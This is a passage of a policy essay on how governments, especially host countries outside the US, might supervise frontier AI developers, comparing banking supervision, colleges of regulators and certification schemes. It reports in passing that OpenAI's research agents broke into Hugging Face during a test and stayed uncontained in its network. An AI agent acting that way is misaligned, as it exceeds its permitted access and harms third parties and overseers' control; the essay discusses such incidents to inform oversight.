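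Regnier gave a sharper warning on 11 September, when a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. He said it was high time for the companies to "get their house in order" and bring their advanced models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen thought the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

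A recall would have had little direct effect on the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, which had never been on the European market and which OpenAI had itself stopped training and using by 25 July. The Commission could have withdrawn GPT-5.6 Sol, but that would have punished European customers for a test they had no part in, without changing the computers on which OpenAI runs its tests. The threat of a recall could only work indirectly, through OpenAI's wish to keep selling in Europe. Boeing had a similar reason to satisfy European regulators about the 737 MAX, but those regulators were judging the aircraft that passengers would board.

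On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, announced at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had sent requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) connected the requests to the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, says the office had found the two companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient.

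These requests were probably a second round, since the office first had to read the voluntary documents and judge them inadequate. By then, twelve weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were also disputing whether the Act covered the incidents. A company that believed it did not could answer the questions about its products, decline those about internal tests, and let the EU's courts decide. The Commission has not publicly moved from requests to an evaluation, a restriction or a fine.

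### What Washington and California did

The US government had acted against Anthropic in June within days of learning about a bypass, but it responded to the break-in with voluntary commitments. In August the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator for AI models (Faegre Drinker, *Artificial Intelligence Briefing*, 2026). On 29 September President Trump and the companies instead signed the commitments, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name is misleading because the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" for all AI, as *What's In A Name?* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) explains.

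On 3 December the White House announced the first deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

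An outside auditor who asked in June what had become of the alert on the 27th might have learned that the agents were still uncontained in OpenAI's research network. But BCCI had outside auditors too, and that was not enough. How much auditors help depends on what they may see and whom they must tell.

Foreign authorities have no right under the Accord to see the auditors' findings, because other countries cannot enforce voluntary commitments between American companies and the US government. The European Commission could demand a copy of an audit report, just as it could demand a company's Californian filings, but Kenya or Brazil could only ask the company to share it.

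Some bills in Congress would go further. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced on 24 September, would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. The board would evaluate risks and set enforceable standards, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Mills reported in October that the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

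Such a board would be the nearest American equivalent to a home supervisor in banking. Foreign authorities would know whom to contact, which they do not now, but the board would belong to the department that cut off foreign users in June without consulting their governments. Other lawmakers want developers to be able to suspend or shut down a model that poses severe risks, according to Tech Policy Press. A shutdown could stop an attack like the one in July, but host countries would want to know who could order it and whether their hospitals would be warned.

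A draft bill in the House of Representatives, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years but let states keep regulating how people use AI. If the bill overrode California's law on frontier developers without a federal replacement, foreign authorities would lose the published risk reports and the yearly summary of incidents. These provide limited information, but a country without its own AI law has few better sources.

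On 16 November, California also sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). An earlier lawsuit had asked a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI said that suit had no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026).

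Foreign officials may learn more from the lawsuits than from any of the other American measures. The parties can demand internal documents from each other, and a ministry in any country can read whatever they file in open court. Those filings could show who at OpenAI knew what in June. But courts can seal sensitive documents, the parties may settle, and evidence that arrives two years after an attack will be too late to help contain it.

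Arnold and Llerena wanted the US and its close allies to share selected information about AI security incidents. They pointed out that the European AI Office would soon hold reports that could be useful in the US. Usually the host country waits for the home country to share information. After July, however, the EU had a formal report on an American company's failure that, on Arnold and Llerena's reading, no American state could clearly have required. Europe therefore has information to offer in exchange, which most host countries lack.

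### Staff, documents and trade

A staff shortage will probably limit the AI Office more than any gap in its powers. Lawfare described the office as significantly underresourced and noted that few independent evaluators are qualified to test frontier models. It cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission's Digital Services Act team started with more staff and with colleagues who had enforced competition law for years.

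National authorities, which supervise most AI products, are also behind. The law required every member state to name a single contact point for market supervision by August 2025, but by March 2026 only eight had told the Commission that they had done so, according to 高. A clinic in one of the other countries might use a tool built on an American model that a well-informed office in Brussels monitors, while no national authority is yet monitoring the tool itself.

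More staff would not end the dependence on company documents. The Digital SME Alliance observed that almost everything known about the Hugging Face incident came from the company responsible for it. Hugging Face saw the attack from its own side, and METR, an outside group, also reviewed the agents' behaviour, but OpenAI arranged that review. EU officials would have to rely on OpenAI's records to find out what happened inside its network, much as Lehman's administrators in London relied on computers in New York.

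Küsters proposed following the example of aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as certified flights. The AI Office has no such team. It can interview staff and appoint outside experts to evaluate a model, but evaluating a model in November cannot show what people at OpenAI decided in June. The company's logs could contain that information, so it is important for the office to request them early, before routine deletion removes the details.

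The office also has to consider the American reaction. McNeil reported that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on big technology companies in the week before the AI rules took effect, and that recent antitrust fines on American companies had annoyed Trump. Since the June export order, the US government might respond to a restriction on one American model by withholding others, as well as by imposing tariffs. European banks, companies and hospitals use American models, and ENISA had only just gained access to two of the strongest when Regnier talked about recalls.

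The Commission has responded to American pressure over its digital rules by saying that they are not up for negotiation. When Trump threatened tariffs in August 2025 against countries with digital taxes and rules that he considered unfair to American companies, the Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate economic activity on its territory. It has been as firm in public about AI. Regnier said in September that the Act was "not just a set of rules on paper anymore", and Virkkunen promised in October to take "all necessary steps" to make companies follow it. Both were responding to doubts about enforcement rather than to a particular trade threat.

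The Commission's actions so far have been fairly consistent with its statements. In 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk AI products to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because European companies worried about falling behind, but it kept the start date for the rules on general-purpose models, which affect American developers most. The slow pace since August is more simply explained by the small size of the AI Office. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic would be a better test of the Commission's resolve, but it may take a while, since the Commission took two years to fine X under the Digital Services Act.

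## Late 2026: Competing proposals for dividing responsibility

By the autumn of 2026 the US government had shown that it could make a model unavailable worldwide with one letter. The EU could demand documents from a developer but could not see what happened inside its laboratories. Governments and researchers were discussing alternatives that differed mainly in whom they made responsible. Under some, the home country would supervise developers and other countries would accept its work. Others would give host countries more control, put a lead supervisor in charge of a college of national supervisors, or have an international body certify each country's rules. Any of them would have to work when the home government is reluctant to act, when other countries urgently need a warning, and when a company doubts that a small country will carry out its threats.

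### How far AI developers resemble banks

Most of these ideas borrow from banking, and the comparison is sound in several ways. In both industries, a few large firms make decisions in one country that affect people in many, and a firm's condition can change quickly between inspections. No authority examines a frontier developer's worldwide operations, just as none examined BCCI's. The small number of developers also makes close supervision affordable. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned 15 to 20 staff to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. Teams of that size for ten frontier developers would take 150 to 200 people, close to the 160 that the think tank Pour Demain recommended for Europe.

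But a bank usually needs a licence before it can take deposits in a country, and it keeps loans and cash there that the authorities can freeze, as Japan and Korea did with Lehman's. An AI developer can serve a country over the internet without a licence or any local assets. The Larch company's subsidiary had a sales team and one lawyer, so a court could have seized little more than its office equipment.

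Bank supervisors also share a common measure. In 1988 the Basel Committee's members agreed that an international bank should hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of its risk-weighted assets. Banks found ways round this crude ratio, but supervisors in Seoul and Frankfurt could at least discuss the same number. AI has no equivalent measure. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals for deciding which training runs need international oversight. The suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 arithmetic operations, a ten-thousandfold difference, and computing power is only a rough guide to danger. The paper also quotes the British institute's view that its tests cannot certify a system as safe.

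*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* tries to supply the missing numbers for models that developers use internally by measuring the computing power at risk, the hours that testers have spent attacking a model, and how robustly the model keeps to its intended behaviour. A laboratory that scaled up faster would automatically need stronger safeguards, much as a bank with riskier loans needs more capital. Supervisors could easily count hours of testing, but the count would rank two hundred hours of poor testing above fifty hours of good testing. Until someone tries the measures on real models, they will be far less established than the 8 per cent ratio for bank capital.

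The third difference is political. When the Basel Committee began, most of its members had large banks and hosted each other's. A supervisor that hid a problem at one of its own banks could expect other supervisors to do the same. Nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so countries such as Portugal and Kenya have no developer whose problems the United States needs to know about.

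AI can also do harm before it becomes a product, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, observe that different parties hold the ability to build AI, the ability to check it and the authority to stop it, with nothing connecting them. A host country that can only close its market has no authority to stop a test in California.

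### Home supervision with recognition by others

The best argument for putting the home country in charge is that it can reach the people who train the models. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Wills proposes forbidding companies to train models above a set amount of computing power unless they submit to supervision. Supervisors could read internal documents, sit in on meetings, question staff at every level, and delay or change a release. They could also find out about unannounced models that a company uses internally. European lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models, but a home supervisor with these powers would not have to wait for them to settle the question.

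Other countries could then rely on the home supervisor instead of repeating its work. A small country would save most of the cost of testing, as it does when it accepts another country's approval of an aircraft. Caputo and colleagues recommended this approach for Britain. They also suggested applying the law to companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the country, even if those companies had no office there.

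The host country would still have work to do at home. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that developers know how their models tend to fail and users know how they will use them, but each lacks the other's knowledge. An American supervisor could examine Larch thoroughly without learning that forty hospitals abroad ran the file-sharing program that Larch could break into. The host's health ministry could have supplied that fact if asked.

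The United States has not shown that it wants this responsibility. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a plan, under White House review in July 2026, for a regulator similar to FINRA, a private body that polices American stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported that it was unclear what the new body would test or who would pay for it. In September the administration settled for the voluntary commitments of the White House Accord.

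Washington does intervene when a release worries it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes the June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI as a licensing scheme in all but name. But a foreign ministry cannot recognise a licence when nobody has published the conditions for it. Even a permanent supervisor might become too close to the companies, especially because they pay so much more than governments. Wills accepts this risk. EASA could not see this kind of problem at the FAA until two 737 MAX aircraft had crashed.

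In September 2026 the White House asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute their new models until US officials had reviewed them. The reason given in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, was "because they're American companies". Anthropic restricted the institute's access to Claude Mythos 5.1. The institute regained access after Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied behind the scenes, according to Butcher (2026), *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Straits Times, 2026) dates the first report of the reversal to 11 October.

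Britain is a close ally of the United States, and its institute had found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). Britain still lost access for several weeks and had no legal means of getting it back. A country with less to offer would probably have waited longer. Recognition would be much safer if the home authority had a written duty to warn other countries within a fixed time, something bank supervisors never fully achieved among themselves.

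A host that has relied on recognition also has little leverage. If it withdraws recognition, it must either check the models itself or keep them out. It therefore needs some power of its own, even if it never expects to use it.

### Host control

Supporters of host control would start with the US government's power to cut off access. After the export order in June, Leicht (2026) wrote in *The Moonshot* that American policy could cut off other countries as "mere collateral damage". The order was not aimed at those countries, so they could not have prevented it by behaving better. A country that sets its own conditions for access, keeps what it needs within its borders and has an alternative ready need not rely on the US government to consider its interests.

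The EU already makes access to its market conditional. A country can also require a developer to have a local company, but for AI, ring-fencing records is more useful than ring-fencing money. The host country could require an AI subsidiary to keep account records, incident reports and a history of changes to safeguards on local servers. In the Larch example, the cyber agency could then have collected the evidence in its own capital instead of writing to San Francisco, and the history would have shown the change to the filter on 6 May. The history would not have included anything about tests that the parent kept to itself.

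A domestic alternative costs much more. Leicht warns countries in *Import Imperatives* not to assume that they will always be able to buy frontier AI, or conclude that each must build its own. He thinks a group of allied democracies should build frontier models together. Tom Reed, introducing an interview with him, puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, less than a fifth of what five American companies will spend on capital projects in 2026, according to figures in Brookings' *Middle power AI agency preserving choice between the United States and China* (2026). Brookings concludes that no coalition of middle powers can match the American spending, and recommends concentrating on critical and regulated uses where control matters more than cost.

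Other proposals are more ambitious. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), by a group of independent experts, aims for Europe to have 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030 (reported in Stanciuc, *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner*, 2026). Oxford Martin School's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* suggests that middle powers could share the early stages of training and specialise in reliable AI for industries that need to trust their tools. Chatham House describes how some countries could instead commit fully to either the United States or China in exchange for guaranteed access. After what happened to Britain in September, it is hard to see what would make such a guarantee reliable.

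For a country of twelve million people, a smaller precaution seems more sensible than any of these proposals. The country could run a downloaded open-weight model on domestic computers and practise moving essential services to it. The model would usually be worse than the best American one, but no foreign government could switch it off, and the country could threaten a ban that would not shut down its own clinics.

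### What a threat is worth

A developer will comply with a host country's rules only if complying costs less than either leaving the market or staying and paying the expected penalty for breaking them. The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance that officials detect a breach and collect the fine.

Suppose the Larch country passes a law that requires outside testing, prompt incident reports and local records. Complying would cost the company €30 million a year, mostly for testing, and its profit in the country before that expense is €20 million a year. The law allows a fine of €180 million, or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. But the company has almost nothing in the country for a court to seize, so it would pay only to avoid a ban, and for a single year it would pay at most the €20 million that the market is worth. The country has a few examiners and would detect one breach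 in five, so the expected penalty is €4 million.

The company therefore stays and ignores the law. Raising the fine to €1 billion would not change this, because the company would still refuse to pay more than €20 million. Better detection would not make it comply either. If officials caught every breach, the company would leave rather than spend €30 million to earn €20 million.

Suppose ten countries of the same size adopt one set of rules, accept the same test results, and agree that all ten will ban the company if it does not pay a fine. Their combined market is worth €200 million a year. Compliance costs €39 million, because the company tests only once and each additional country adds only €1 million for local records and contacts. The company would now pay the full €180 million to avoid the ban.

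| € million a year | One country | Ten countries, separate examiners | Ten countries, joint examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying | 30 | 39 | 39 |
| Value of the market | 20 | 200 | 200 |
| Largest fine the company would pay | 20 | 180 | 180 |
| Chance that officials catch a breach | 1 in 5 | 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| Expected penalty | 4 | 36 | 90 |
| The company's most profitable choice | Stay and break the rules | Stay and break the rules | Comply |

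Surprisingly, the ten countries in the middle column still narrowly fail when they combine their markets but leave detection to ten small offices. They succeed once a joint team raises the chance of detection to one in two. Fifty examiners at €150,000 each would cost €7.5 million a year, or about six cents for each resident of the ten countries.

The group could also remain effective after losing some members. With four members left, the expected penalty would be €40 million and compliance would cost €33 million, so the company would still comply. With three left, the expected penalty would fall to €30 million and compliance would cost €32 million, so it would not. A developer would therefore have reason to offer individual members early access or a new data centre in return for leaving. Each member would also have to switch off a service that its own people use. This would be easier if a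 rival developer had already accepted the rules, because customers could move to its model.

The numbers are invented, and a company planning many years ahead might pay more to keep a small market. But the result fits what has happened. At the same profit per person, the EU's 450 million people would be worth €750 million a year to the Larch company. Hacker, Krishnan and Mauer's *Global AI Governance—Part 2* calls the handful of states that can enforce their digital rules abroad "regulatory oligarchs" and advises the rest to form coalitions.

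Some groundwork for pooling exists. In September 2026 Norway and Finland launched an initiative at the United Nations for international control of AI, and more than 20 countries joined, including Germany, Canada and Ireland, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*. In October Britain and Canada agreed to share information on frontier AI risks and to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges, according to Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). The UN initiative has more members and the partnership has the examiners, but neither includes a promise to ban a company together, which the threat depends on.

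### The objection that national rules would conflict

Developers can object that dozens of national regimes over one provider would be unworkable, and the example partly supports them. If each of the ten countries required its own tests, compliance would cost €300 million a year for markets worth €200 million. Complying would lose the company money in every country, and patients in all ten might lose the booking service. Rules can also contradict each other. One country might order a company to keep users' conversations for a year to help investigators, and another might order it to delete them after a month.

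The objection is weaker where countries want the same things. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found four measures for frontier developers that recur in American and foreign legislation. Hacker and colleagues recommend writing such measures into international technical standards, partly because the bodies that set them usually give each country one vote. But even basic terms can be hard to agree on. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that governments define "AI" inconsistently. It also expects chip manufacturers to prefer one multilateral standard to several sets of rules. Developers probably do too, so a group of host countries with a common test could offer them something they want.

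A conflict between a host country and the home country is harder to resolve. A common standard would not have settled September's disagreement over British access to new models. Anthropic did what the White House asked, and may have done so because the British institute could not penalize the company, whereas the Commerce Department had forced it to switch off two models three months earlier.

### A lead supervisor and a college

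A standing group of regulators might notice such conflicts sooner and present a company with one set of demands. Bennett (2026), in *How a Small Swiss City Could Help Regulators*, argues for such a group in online safety. He used to run international online safety at Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, and wrote after xAI's Grok had produced sexualised images of real people. Regulators in several countries had pursued xAI with little practical coordination and without sharing what they were learning. Bennett thinks they will probably never agree on which content should be illegal, but that they could agree on when companies must assess their risks, how to judge the assessments, and what to do about bad ones.

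For frontier AI, each large developer could have its own supervisory college. A lead supervisor would collect documents, arrange tests and draft conclusions, and the other members would contribute reports of local incidents. The company would answer each question once. A small country would see much of what a large one saw, and the company could not tell it that everyone else was satisfied. It would not matter much if the arrangement began voluntarily. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that banking supervision also started by agreement and later became binding through legislation.

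In banking, the supervisor in a bank's home country leads. For most frontier AI developers that would be an American authority, and the obvious candidates are the Commerce Department, which cut off foreign users in June, and its testing centre, CAISI. President Trump's position makes an American lead unlikely for now. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported that Trump told the UN General Assembly he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hours later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed that Britain act as an "honest broker" for a single set of global standards.

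Hosts could instead choose the EU's AI Office as the lead authority, since it can already demand documents, order evaluations and share confidential information with authorities abroad. But the office is short of staff, and its duty is to protect Europeans. Other members would need deadlines and a written right to information, because a lead authority that sets its own pace can delay everyone, as some critics say the Irish data-protection authority did.

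Britain hopes for a broader agreement through the G20 group of large economies, which it will chair in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed Manchester Compact on human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. The government will seek international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ministers have reason to avoid a quarrel with Washington so soon after Britain regained access to American models. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block or weaken the compact. Caputo and colleagues argued that domestic law is a key part of international regulation. A British law would give the country some bargaining power even if the G20 agreed on nothing.

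A college can only circulate information that its members collect. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), the World Internet Conference, whose contributors include many Chinese companies and institutes, assessed public evidence on 24 countries up to the end of August. It found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven countries, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in how countries exchange information about risks across borders.

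*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* describes a system in which whoever finds a dangerous ability reports it to a government clearinghouse, which passes the warning to the people who can defend the systems at risk. If this had worked across borders in the Larch example, the testers' finding about the old file-sharing program would have reached the forty hospitals in the spring. The warning could have named the program without explaining the attack, so criminals would have learned little from it.

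Even a well-informed college must rely on its members to punish a company under their own laws, and they would face the arithmetic of the ten countries. BCCI's college showed how easily each member can wait for another to act, so members would do well to agree in advance what each will do if the lead supervisor reports a serious breach.

### Certifying countries

The review by Scholefield and colleagues includes a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and others for "jurisdictional certification", in which an international body would judge countries' supervision of AI rather than individual models. Countries would refuse imports whose supply chains involve AI from places without a certificate. The international body's judgment would replace the separate ones that each host country had to make under the 1992 Basel standards.

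Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that countries require developers to announce large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft, report on how they use their data centres, and submit to independent tests. An agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would check that each country enforced these rules. Countries without its certificate could not import the most advanced chips.

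The proposal's greatest strength is that few companies can make these chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each export-controlled civilian good with nuclear uses, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI chip supply chain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds lesser penalties, such as suspending a violator's export privileges or cutting off its access to chip-design software. The American Validated End User programme is a modest precedent. Since 2007 it has let approved foreign buyers receive controlled goods without individual licences if they accept monitoring.

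Certification could also produce better information than a college, because inspectors would not depend on what the home government chose to share. Scholefield and colleagues go further and recommend a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes could pause development. In the Hugging Face case, such a network might have asked about the agents' behaviour in June. But an agency that inspects once a year would learn about a crisis no faster than anyone else unless members had to report incidents to it immediately. It might also certify a country whose regulator was about to fail. The FAA's record would probably have impressed an inspector in early 2017, but the agency approved the 737 MAX that March.

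The difficulty is getting the United States to submit to the scheme. A country that must import chips has a strong reason to seek a certificate, so the scheme would work well on a future home country that wanted to train its own frontier models. But American companies design most of the leading chips, and Belfield's plan builds on American export controls, so the country with the most developers would also control the main penalty. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips and the Netherlands makes the most important machines for producing them, so in theory they could threaten to withhold supplies. But Taiwan depends on the United States for its defence and is very unlikely to do so. China would have reason to see the agreement as a way to keep it behind.

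Opinion inside the industry is mixed. In May 2026 OpenAI supported a global AI body led by the United States, with China as a member, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog* (2026). Such a body might accept certification if the two governments saw it as a way to check each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under their 1987 agreement to inspect each other's missile sites. Smaller countries would gain from the inspections but have little say over the standards.

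If Washington refuses, host countries could still jointly certify home countries and restrict imports from those that fail. The group would have to be large enough to pass the test that the single Larch country failed, and willing to give up American models for as long as the dispute lasted.

Belfield expects that the institutions he proposes may take years or decades to build, as the nuclear regime did. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, who was chief scientist at the British institute, warned in October that superintelligent AI could emerge within 12 months. If Irving is even roughly right, no certifying agency will exist in time, and countries will have to rely on whatever warnings, records and fallback systems they can arrange in 2027.
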